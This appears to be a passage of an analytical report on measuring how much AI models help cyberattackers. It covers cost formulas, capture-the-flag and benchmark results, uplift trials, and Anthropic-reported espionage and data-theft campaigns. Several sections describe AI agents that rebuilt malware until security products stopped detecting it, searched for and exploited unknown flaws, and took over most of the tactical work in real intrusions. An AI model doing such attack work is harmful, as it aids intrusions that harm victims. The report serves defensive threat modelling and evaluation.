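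Even if weaponisation cost nothing, an attacker could afford at most 1.56 times as many attacks, because the other phases would cost the same. Halving the cost of the three most expensive phases has about the same effect as eliminating the cost of the most expensive one. A model that is moderately useful throughout an attack can therefore help an attacker as much as one that excels at a single phase.

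To afford ten times as many attacks, the attacker would need AI to cut the total cost by 90%, and no single phase could provide that saving. If Claude's 80–90% share of the tactical work for GTG-1002 had cut costs by the same percentage, the group could have afforded five to ten times as many attacks. The real saving was probably different, but only a system that works across most phases could save anything like that much, which is one reason to take agentic use seriously.

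The calculation leaves out how often attacks succeed. Suppose AI improves a criminal's phishing emails so that four in a hundred recipients give up their passwords instead of two. The emails cost the same, but the criminal gets twice as many passwords. If AI also made weaponisation free, the criminal could afford 1.56 times as many attacks and would get about 3.1 times as many victims.

It also leaves out people who could not have carried out the attack before. The survey gives the time a median expert would need, but a beginner might never have managed to write working malware, so there is no earlier figure from which to calculate a saving. New kinds of attack have no historical figures either. Malware that queries a model for instructions while running on a victim's phone does not resemble any of the historical attacks listed in the study.

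Saving time can matter more to an attacker than saving money. If AI cuts the time needed to turn a software update into an attack from a week to an afternoon, the attacker saves little in salary but can reach many victims before they install the update.

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed combining their results in a score that compares the cost of attacks with and without AI. They likened their archetypes to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. Statisticians price the same basket every month so that a change in its total cost reflects changes in prices rather than in what people bought. Similarly, a developer could estimate the cost of the same seven attacks for each new model and see how it changes.

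Rodriguez and colleagues list their archetypes without weights. An inflation basket has weights because a rise in rents affects most households more than a rise in the price of salt. Suppose AI made phishing 40% cheaper and zero-day attacks 10% cheaper. The average saving would be 25% if the two counted equally, but 37% if nine in ten attacks were phishing. Attackers can also switch to whichever attack has become cheapest, and an index with fixed weights would not reflect that shift.

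The researchers presented the potential savings as a heat map, with shading to mark the phases of each archetype where AI could reduce costs most. It covers six of the archetypes and omits cross-site scripting. A defender can use the shading to decide which phases to examine first, but it doesn't provide the percentages required for the formula above.

### Tests for neglected phases

To test these phases, the company Pattern Labs helped Google DeepMind write 50 new capture-the-flag challenges. They wrote new ones because existing hacking competitions are public, so a model may have seen their solutions during training. In some challenges, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single system. In others, it had to avoid detection or work its way through a simulated network. The model could give up to 30 commands in each attempt.

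Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model the researchers tested, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones, which only checked that it could follow instructions, along with four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Another version of the study reports 12 solved, none of them hard, but its own list of successes adds up to 11. The model often made small errors in commands, which could ruin a long series of steps, or kept trying variations of an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model would not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

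It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting flaws. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, which add up to 11 of 50. If those were the counts, the gap between reconnaissance and exploitation isn't meaningful, because each percentage reflects a single success.

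The high result for staying hidden supports one of the study's main conclusions. Flynn and colleagues write that existing tests often overlook evasion and persistence (keeping long-term access to a system), although AI could be particularly effective there. The claim about existing tests is convincing, because most hacking puzzles end when the model gets in, while many real attackers still have to stay hidden for weeks. Attackers did care about this phase, since most of the accounts that Guru and colleagues later coded had sought help with staying hidden.

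The evidence that AI is especially effective at evasion is weaker. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on these challenges because they required fewer steps in perfect order. In several, the model could also see exactly how the detection worked. When it had to search a large set of files without being noticed, it succeeded in 50% of attempts with this information and 5% without it. When it had to encrypt files, as ransomware does, it succeeded in 44% with the information and 10% without it. A third pair of challenges used dedicated security software, and the model succeeded in 10% of attempts either way. Real attackers usually have to guess how a victim's security software detects attacks, so the lower figures are probably closer to what the model would have achieved in a real attack.

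The tests also had a gap, because the study's list of representative techniques includes neither writing phishing emails nor denial of service. It does cover scanning networks, SQL injection, man-in-the-middle attacks and ways of sending out stolen data, among others. Phishing is the first of the seven archetypes, and the catalogues contain many cases of attackers who wanted help with it. Phishing is hard to test by hiding text on a computer, because success depends on whether a person believes the message. An uplift study with human recipients would be a better test.

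Despite these shortcomings, the approach keeps its main advantage. A developer who starts from attack chains rather than available puzzles has to explain which part of a real attack each test represents, and can notice when a part has no test.

### What became of the framework

Google continued to use the method in its decisions about new models. When it assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it kept the 50 challenges, concentrated on the 12 hard ones, and grouped the necessary skills into reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security. Pattern Labs also helped write 13 harder challenges, each requiring several stages of an attack, such as research, a break-in, exploring the network and a second break-in. The new set covers all seven archetypes.

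| Model | 12 hard challenges | 13 multi-stage challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 solved | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 solved | No result published |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 solved | 0 solved from start to finish |

Within eight months of the original study, newer models had solved nearly all the hard challenges. The results are not perfectly comparable, because Google gave the newer models better tools, including web search, and between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, only one of which had to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro also solved two of its 11 completed challenges through shortcuts the designers had not intended, though Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

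Scoring a model on its best of many attempts is a sensible way to measure some dangers. An attacker looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can let a model fail 199 times with little consequence, but each failure inside a victim's network may raise an alarm. A model with a given score may therefore help an attacker a lot with weaponisation and much less in the phases after a break-in.

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached what it calls a Critical Capability Level, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. The model's failure on all 13 multi-stage challenges was important evidence for this conclusion. Yet two months earlier, Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 using Claude for most phases of real intrusions, a few of which succeeded.

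Part of the explanation may be that the two companies were dealing with different models. More importantly, GTG-1002's operators guided and checked Claude's work, while the model in Google's challenges had to get through every stage on its own. A model that fails a test of complete attacks can still do most of the work for people who know how to correct it, so a threat modeller shouldn't treat a score of zero as evidence that a model is of little use to attackers.

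Gemini 3 Pro no longer represents current models well. In late 2026, Google DeepMind published scores for its Gemini 4 models and competing models on several cybersecurity benchmarks.

| Model | CWE-bench | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 71.0% | 54.8% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | 42.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.0% | 42.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 34.5% | No score given |
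| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.0% | No score given | No score given |

Gemini 4 Neon followed in November, scoring 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro and 51.3% on WebExploitBench, compared with 37.1% for Opus 5.5 on the latter. A company advertising its models can choose benchmarks that suit them, so the ranking matters less than the general level. Several companies' models now do well on these tests, with the largest differences on ExploitGym and WebExploitBench.

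As their names suggest, these benchmarks mostly concern flaws in software. They don't correspond to the seven archetypes, and a 90% score on one can't be entered in the cost formula as a 90% saving in any phase. They may provide some evidence about zero-day attacks and SQL injection, but very little about phishing. The published scores repeat the pattern that Rodriguez and colleagues criticised, covering breaking in much more than staying hidden afterwards.

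Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) has tried to fill this gap with *Introducing SOLVE+*, which presents a scale for rating the difficulty of complete attack scenarios. The company argues that sustaining a whole intrusion takes different abilities from solving separate tasks, because the attacker must connect many tasks, stay hidden and follow a plan over several phases. If other companies adopted the scale, they could compare results on complete attacks, which is difficult while each uses private challenges of unknown difficulty.

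High benchmark scores also don't lead to visible harm straight away. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. The benchmarks may exaggerate what a model can do in a real attack, but it is equally possible that OpenAI's safeguards worked or that attackers needed more time. The cost framework can't show which explanation is right, because it estimates what an attack would cost, not how many people would choose to carry one out.

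Safeguards and account bans give less protection once an open-weight model reaches the same level. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an open-weight model that was four to seven months behind the best models. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer attacks in simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, attackers will be able to download models in the first half of 2027 that have the abilities measured in late 2026.

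## How much uplift can be inferred from recorded attempts?

A catalogue records what attackers achieved with AI but not what they would have achieved without it, and uplift depends on both. Suppose the thief from the earlier examples uses AI and breaks into twelve companies in a month. If he could have broken into ten without it, AI raised his output by a fifth. If he could have broken into only two, AI multiplied his output by six. If he could not have broken into any, AI made him capable of break-ins, and the uplift can't be expressed as a ratio. The AI company's logs could look the same in all three cases.

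Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Its cases involving suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters include examples of speed and scale. One affiliate went from a single token stolen from a developer to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took sign-in tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Depth seems to mean how far attackers get inside a victim's systems and how much they can do there. Anthropic found that the operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

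These figures describe only attacks that used AI. To tell whether AI sped up a three-hour intrusion, we would need to know how long the same intrusion would have taken without it.

### Use, steps and victims

An attacker who uses AI heavily may still gain little from it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 20 people an AI coding agent for an eight-hour penetration test and compared them with 20 people who had no AI. Those who used the agent more tended to score higher, but some people with similar usage got very different results. An attacker may also make many requests because their code keeps failing.

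The share of steps that AI carries out is no better a measure of uplift. When Yu and colleagues had the same agent attack the same network alone, it did all of the work and found 22 security weaknesses, more than the average participant in either group. But it never got into the internal network, while three of the 20 people without AI did. Claude's 80–90% share of the tactical work for GTG-1002 therefore doesn't measure uplift either.

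The number of victims depends heavily on which target the attacker chooses. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anyone who broke into that provider without AI could also have reached those customers' data. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts of this kind, so a long list of victims is weak evidence of uplift from AI.

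### Comparisons with the past

An attacker's earlier operations are the most obvious substitute for the missing comparison, because the attacker's skill and aims stay roughly the same. But other things usually change along with the use of AI. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal, moved from hotel-booking and financial platforms to AI companies, so any difference in results could come from the new targets, from experience or from a better model.

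Epoch AI found the same problem in evidence from defenders when it reviewed Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the model so that they could find flaws in their own software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. These increases may overstate the model's uplift, because the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

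One of the hardest tests of Mythos Preview was on curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear.

There was better evidence on exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Different models had attempted the same benchmark tasks, so Epoch AI could combine about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. However, these results compare one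 model with another, so they don't show how much more a given attacker would achieve with either.

A second substitute is to compare an AI-assisted operation with similar ones from before AI. This can mislead because attackers were changing anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the security firm Secureworks showing that the average time ransomware attackers spent inside a network before striking fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023, before attackers had widely adopted AI. Secureworks thought attackers were probably hurrying because defenders had become better at spotting the early signs. An analyst who compared a three-hour AI-assisted intrusion in 2026 with the 2022 average would credit AI with a speed-up that had mostly happened without it.

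### Expert estimates

When no earlier operation is comparable, experts can estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The security company Palo Alto Networks, one of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Taken literally, that is at least 17 times faster. But nobody did the year of work for comparison, and a tester might have spent that year on different things.

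Murray and colleagues show how far experts can differ even when they follow a careful procedure. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts estimated how AI of different abilities would change each part of a ransomware attack, discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a particular step would succeed, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

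Such estimates are therefore more useful for identifying which parts of an attack AI is likely to affect than for judging the size of the effect. They are also hard to correct, because an expert who overestimates the time an attack would have taken without AI rarely finds out.

### Controlled trials

A controlled trial directly compares people working with AI to people working without it. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance.

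*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, an American research organisation, and it ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people three attack chains to complete, and half the participants had access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster.

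Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but there may still have been uplift. If each group had contained 40 novices, and 20% had finished without AI and 38% with it, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice as large. The model's refusals may also have reduced the effect, since an attacker with an unrestricted model would not lose time to them. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

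The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started, by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue. If they are right, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks even where it helps little with the later steps.

The first study's results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and intervened mainly when a program got stuck. Participants in the first study had up to eight hours and used chatbots.

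This tested the agent rather than a new group of people, so it was not a second uplift trial. One model also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target, and nobody was there to notice the attack and respond. Even so, a novice who can install Claude Code would probably gain at least something on tasks that novices with chatbots nearly always failed.

Yu and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembled how attackers now work. They matched their 40 participants in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. The AI was Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Participants had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as they could in a simulated company network, including an internal part they could not reach directly from outside.

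| Result | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Average number of high-severity or critical weaknesses | 9.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Average number of systems with a weakness found | 5.7 | 2.55 | 2.2 |
| Share of people who got into the internal network | 65% | 15% | 4.3 |
| Best individual score | 135 | 158 | 0.85 |

The uplift is large, but its size depends on what is measured. A modeller interested in how many intruders get inside would use a ratio of 4.3, though this is imprecise because it compares 13 people with three. One interested in how many weaknesses they find would use 2.7. The best tester in the study did not have AI.

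Among the people in the trial who got into the internal network, those with AI found weaknesses on an average of 7.77 systems and those without on 8.00. AI seems to have helped many more people get in without taking them further once inside. However, the three who got in without AI were presumably among the strongest testers, so this comparison probably understates how much AI helped in the later stages.

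The studies disagree about who benefits most. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, found the reverse in a three-day competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams with AI gained considerably, while less-skilled ones had weaker results. The competition was not a randomised trial, and the teams that used AI agents probably differed from the 958 that did not, so the RAND result deserves more weight on the question of who gained from chatbots. It remains unclear whether experts or beginners gain more from agents.

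None of these studies fully reproduces a criminal's situation. A criminal without AI can buy stolen passwords or finished malware, so AI may help criminals less than it helped volunteers who had no such alternatives. A criminal also has more than eight hours and can attack thousands of targets, which leaves more room for AI to help. Real defenders, however, might catch a fast and noisy agent before it achieved anything.

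### GTG-20006 and the rebuilt tools

The first of two cases from September 2026 is the Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and considers its attribution consistent with public reporting linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The actor used its own malware and had AI agents check whether security products had begun to detect it. When a product had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for further attacks. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions. The actor also used AI to set up phishing infrastructure and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

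Anthropic infers that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. A new detection used to force an espionage group to spend time and money replacing its tools. Anthropic writes that now, "at least in theory", a capable attacker can get past detections faster than defenders can produce them.

The case is good evidence that the group automated this work, but other factors could explain part of its success. If the link to Midnight Blizzard is correct, the operators belonged to an established espionage group that could presumably have rebuilt its malware by hand. Tools for disguising malware are also not new, and Murray and colleagues cite prices of $50 to $250 a month for criminal services of this type. A group could already automate some of the work cheaply, so the uplift is only what the agents added beyond that.

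Anthropic does not report how long the agents took to rebuild a detected program, or how long the group used to take. Comparing the two times would measure the uplift in speed. Security firms that had followed the group for years might be able to estimate them by comparing the date of each new detection with the date an undetected version appeared. Rebuilding a program also helps mainly against detections that recognise its fixed features. A defender who looks for suspicious behaviour, such as the bulk export of a mailbox, could still notice the attack after the malware had changed.

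AI may also have helped the group analyse stolen material in more depth. The group stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the system's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A team without AI might have needed weeks, or might have lacked anyone with the right expertise. But a state espionage group can often call on specialists, so the time saved is unknown.

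AI probably let GTG-20006 keep more operations going with fewer people. It is much less certain that the group reached victims it could not have reached before.

### GTG-10007 and the undergraduates

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group with two undergraduate operators, is the stronger candidate for uplift in ability. The group had AI agents search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, write code to exploit them and test the code on its own copies. The agents kept working while the operators were away. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen "possible" unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. The group also took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

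Anthropic argues that shortages of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them once limited cyber operations. It thinks groups like this one have eased both shortages by automating vulnerability research. This would be uplift in ability if the operators could not have found the vulnerabilities themselves.

The word "undergraduate" makes the operators sound less skilled than they may have been. Both were at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group also had other members, whose skills Anthropic does not describe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* leaves out the other members and refers to "two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated exploit foundry", so a reader could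 easily conclude that two students had done the work of a state team.

The dozen flaws are uncertain as well. Anthropic calls them possible, and any of them could be a false alarm or already known to the manufacturer. In curl, four of the five problems that Mythos Preview reported were false. That ratio can't be applied to GTG-10007, which used different models on software that may have had fewer earlier checks, but it shows how much a count could fall after verification. The evidence is better for the group's separate research on a major security product, because the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory. It also had working exploits for several kinds of network and security equipment.

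There is no record of how many flaws the same people found in a month without AI. If they found one or two, a dozen real flaws would be a large increase. If they found none, AI would have given the group a new ability. The laboratory results make some uplift likely, but the case does not show that untrained people can now do this work.

### Putting the evidence into a risk model

A quantitative risk model breaks the estimate of uplift into smaller questions. The basic formula is:

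expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

An analyst can estimate the effect of AI by calculating the result for a world without useful AI and for a world with it, then comparing the two.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few such models of AI and cyberattacks are publicly available. The most detailed set comes from the research organisation SaferAI, whose general method is described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They began with Google DeepMind's seven archetypes but added fuller scenarios such as ransomware, because a category like phishing covers only one step of an attack.

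One of the nine covers ransomware groups of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized businesses through flaws in systems connected to the internet. Murray and colleagues estimated that there would be ten such groups in a world without AI, with a range from one to 40. Starting with 700 affiliates of ransomware services, they assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size and that 80 of those attacked businesses of the right size. They assumed that about 32 of the 80 would both lock and steal data, and that ten of those would get in by exploiting a flaw.

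The model uses estimates of 200 attempts per group per year, with a range from 75 to 500, and a success rate of about 10%. For 10 groups, this implies roughly 10 × 200 × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year.

The example below uses these three values as its baseline. The harm per success and all the values with AI are invented for illustration and are not forecasts.

| Term | Without AI | With AI, low | With AI, high | What a catalogue contributes |
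|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 10 | 20 | Examples of new kinds of actor, but no total |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 300 | 600 | Speed and number of targets in well-documented campaigns |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% | 20% | Successes and failures where the company's logs cover the intrusion |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 | Losses of a few victims, seldom in money |
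| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $150 million | $1.8 billion | |

AI increases the expected harm by half in the low case and 18-fold in the high case, although no single term more than triples. Because the terms multiply, moderate disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the result. A few impressive cases therefore aren't enough to determine the size of the uplift.

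The same is true of the steps that determine the chance of success. Murray and colleagues assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step. Their most likely values for the nine uncertain steps range from a 50% chance of running malicious code on the victim's systems to a 90% chance of collecting data. Multiplied together, the nine values give about 6%, a little below the 10% they use elsewhere. If AI raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75%, the whole attack would succeed one and a half times as often. A phase that accounts for little of an attack's cost can still be the one where most attempts fail.

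Murray and colleagues distinguish three forms of uplift that fit this structure. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each makes, which is sixfold in the high case above. Efficacy uplift is the increase in the chance of success, which is twofold here. Target uplift lets attackers take on larger or better-defended victims. The speed and scale that Anthropic describes mostly affect volume, while depth mostly affects efficacy and the harm per success.

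A catalogue is most useful for estimating how many attempts each actor makes, since a developer whose model runs the attacks can count them. It could also help estimate the chance of success. Murray and colleagues complain that there is little public data on failed attacks, because attackers hardly ever publicise them, but logs of agentic attacks contain failures as well as successes. The French-speaking activist, for example, got inside 14 of 42 organisations, a success rate of 33%. Anthropic selected that campaign as notable, so it would be a mistake to use its rate as the average for all attackers. If Anthropic published the same two numbers for every documented campaign, modellers could estimate the average much better.

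The catalogue doesn't show what attackers would have achieved without AI. Murray and colleagues estimated that baseline from older statistics and expert judgement, then estimated how each term in their calculation of expected harm would change if AI could solve particular benchmark tasks. With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by leading states and for ransomware against large companies, because small decreases in several terms added up to a large one. For all but one scenario, the estimates came from a language model simulating several experts, and the human experts in the remaining scenario sometimes predicted more than ten times as much uplift. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers in decisions.

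For espionage, the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled state operators. Nine months later, Anthropic described GTG-20006, a group that had built AI into nearly every part of its work. This does not prove that AI helped the group overall, but its members would be unlikely to rely on AI so heavily if they found it a hindrance.

Catalogues provide even less evidence about the most extreme attacks. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. That much damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. No collection of past attempts contains anything close to it, so any estimate of uplift has to come from analysing what such an attack would involve.

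### Faster attacks or new attackers

The recorded attempts have two common interpretations. One is that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, which is throughput uplift. The other is that it lets people with little skill do what used to require a team, which is capability uplift.

The first has more direct support. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, reports that none of the intrusions in Anthropic's September cases relied on a new technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords and keys or equipment its owners had not updated, and AI did the routine work very quickly. GTG-20006 fits this description, as do the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who used familiar methods to steal data at an unusual pace.

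But attackers can gain new abilities without new techniques. Someone who can now carry out a well-known attack that they could never have managed before has gained an ability, even if defenders have seen the attack a hundred times. Riley also quotes Anthropic's finding that individual operators handled dozens of victims at once, which an expert could not easily have done alone, whatever the techniques. The absence of new techniques is therefore evidence about what kinds of attack defenders will face, but it is little evidence about who will be able to carry them out.

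The best evidence for the second reading comes from outside the catalogues. In 2025, novices with chatbots almost never completed RAND's harder challenges. By April 2026, an agent could complete all of them for anyone able to install it, at least on systems that nobody was defending. The recorded cases are weaker evidence because we rarely know what the attacker could do before using AI. The students in GTG-10007 had relevant training. Anthropic judged that a lone activist did work that once took many skilled people, but that judgement relies on an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

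The two effects can also come from the same improvement. If AI cuts the work for an attack from six months to a week, an experienced group can attack more often, and someone who would have given up after a month can now finish. A modeller who includes only the higher throughput will leave out these new attackers. Modellers can reasonably treat higher throughput as established for some attackers and give new, less skilled attackers a separate estimate with a wide range.

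## Can outsiders check the catalogues, and do other sources agree?

Outsiders can check some of what AI companies publish about attackers. An organisation can search its own logs for an attacker's addresses, and a security firm can look for the attacker's malware. It is much harder to check how much of the work AI did, because the best evidence is in the AI company's private logs. Governments and security firms broadly agree that AI is making familiar attacks faster and more common, but some of their evidence comes from the AI companies. Nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks.

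### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic published its account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025. Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let others look for the same attack. Toby Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that readers therefore had no way to find out whether they were also victims.

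Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same objection and added that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", as quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The technology news site The Stack collected harsher comments. A consultant known as Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive security specialist known as djnn asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken and how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that requests for technical details went unanswered.

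Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This partly addresses the complaint, since those organisations could search for the attackers. A manufacturer without an agreement could not, and independent researchers still had nothing they could test in public.

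Critics also doubted how much the AI had done. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted the claimed autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the case looked like "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

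Klein's comments support some of these doubts. He told CyberScoop that building the framework around Claude was the hardest part of the operation, and that people had done it. Anthropic's figure of 80–90% covers tactical work during the campaign, so it apparently leaves out this preparation. Klein also gave a rough estimate of uplift, saying the same campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. That estimate rests on Anthropic's judgement, and outsiders would need a breakdown of the tasks to test it.

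Some critics found the story implausible. The Grugq, a well-known researcher, asked why Chinese hackers needed an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a state group would more naturally have built its own system, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work and the group accepted the risk of discovery. Anthropic's later cases fit this, since the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 also used Claude and several Chinese AI developers tried hard to copy it. But these cases also come from Anthropic, so they won't persuade anyone who distrusts its first account.

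The public evidence that the group was Chinese is also limited. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese operations, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not reveal. Office hours are easy to imitate and fit many employers, so the attribution depends mainly on the overlaps, which outsiders have not seen in detail.

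Others defended Anthropic's decision to publish. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, argues that only AI providers can see this kind of misuse, so security teams that dismiss their reports as hype will miss real warnings. Forrester also thinks it is unfair to hold AI companies to the standards of the best security firms, many of which disclose little about attacks on themselves. According to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, took the case seriously at a conference in March 2026 because the attack had worked. Joyce was relying on Anthropic's account of the successful intrusions, so his opinion is evidence that an expert finds the case plausible but does not independently confirm it.

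The public could not verify the report, as critics said, but missing indicators are not evidence that Anthropic invented the campaign. Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques matters less to a threat modeller than to a defender looking for something new to block, since familiar attacks can still become more frequent. Google and Mandiant have since described other agentic intrusions, which makes the general story easier to believe, but their accounts don't corroborate the specific figure of 80–90%.

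### What indicators can confirm

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several cases. For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, it has headings for where the attackers sent stolen data, the messaging groups they used and the addresses they worked from. It also names the malware in its Russian espionage case. An organisation that finds one of the addresses in its logs learns that someone connected from there. If the date and behaviour also fit, it can be fairly confident that it was the same attacker.

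Indicators can therefore help confirm that an attacker's infrastructure existed, that the attacker reached a particular victim, and that two publishers are describing the same campaign. However, *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that attackers often abandon infrastructure before anyone publishes its details. An organisation that keeps its logs for only a few weeks may then find no match, even if the attacker reached it. An address can also belong to a commercial service that many unrelated people use, which would produce false matches.

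None of these traces shows that AI did the work. The victim's logs record the commands that arrived, but not who or what wrote them. Speed is a clue, but ordinary scripts are fast too. A proper check would compare the AI company's log of commands its model issued with the victim's log of commands received. If the two matched in content and timing, an auditor could work out how much of the intrusion came from the model and publish that share without releasing either log.

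Outsiders can sometimes find good evidence that attackers used AI at all. According to The Stack, the security firm Volexity concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that a suspected Chinese group, UTA0388, used language models. Volexity based this on the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns, and acknowledged that no single clue was conclusive. It also published indicators, which Anthropic did not do in November 2025.

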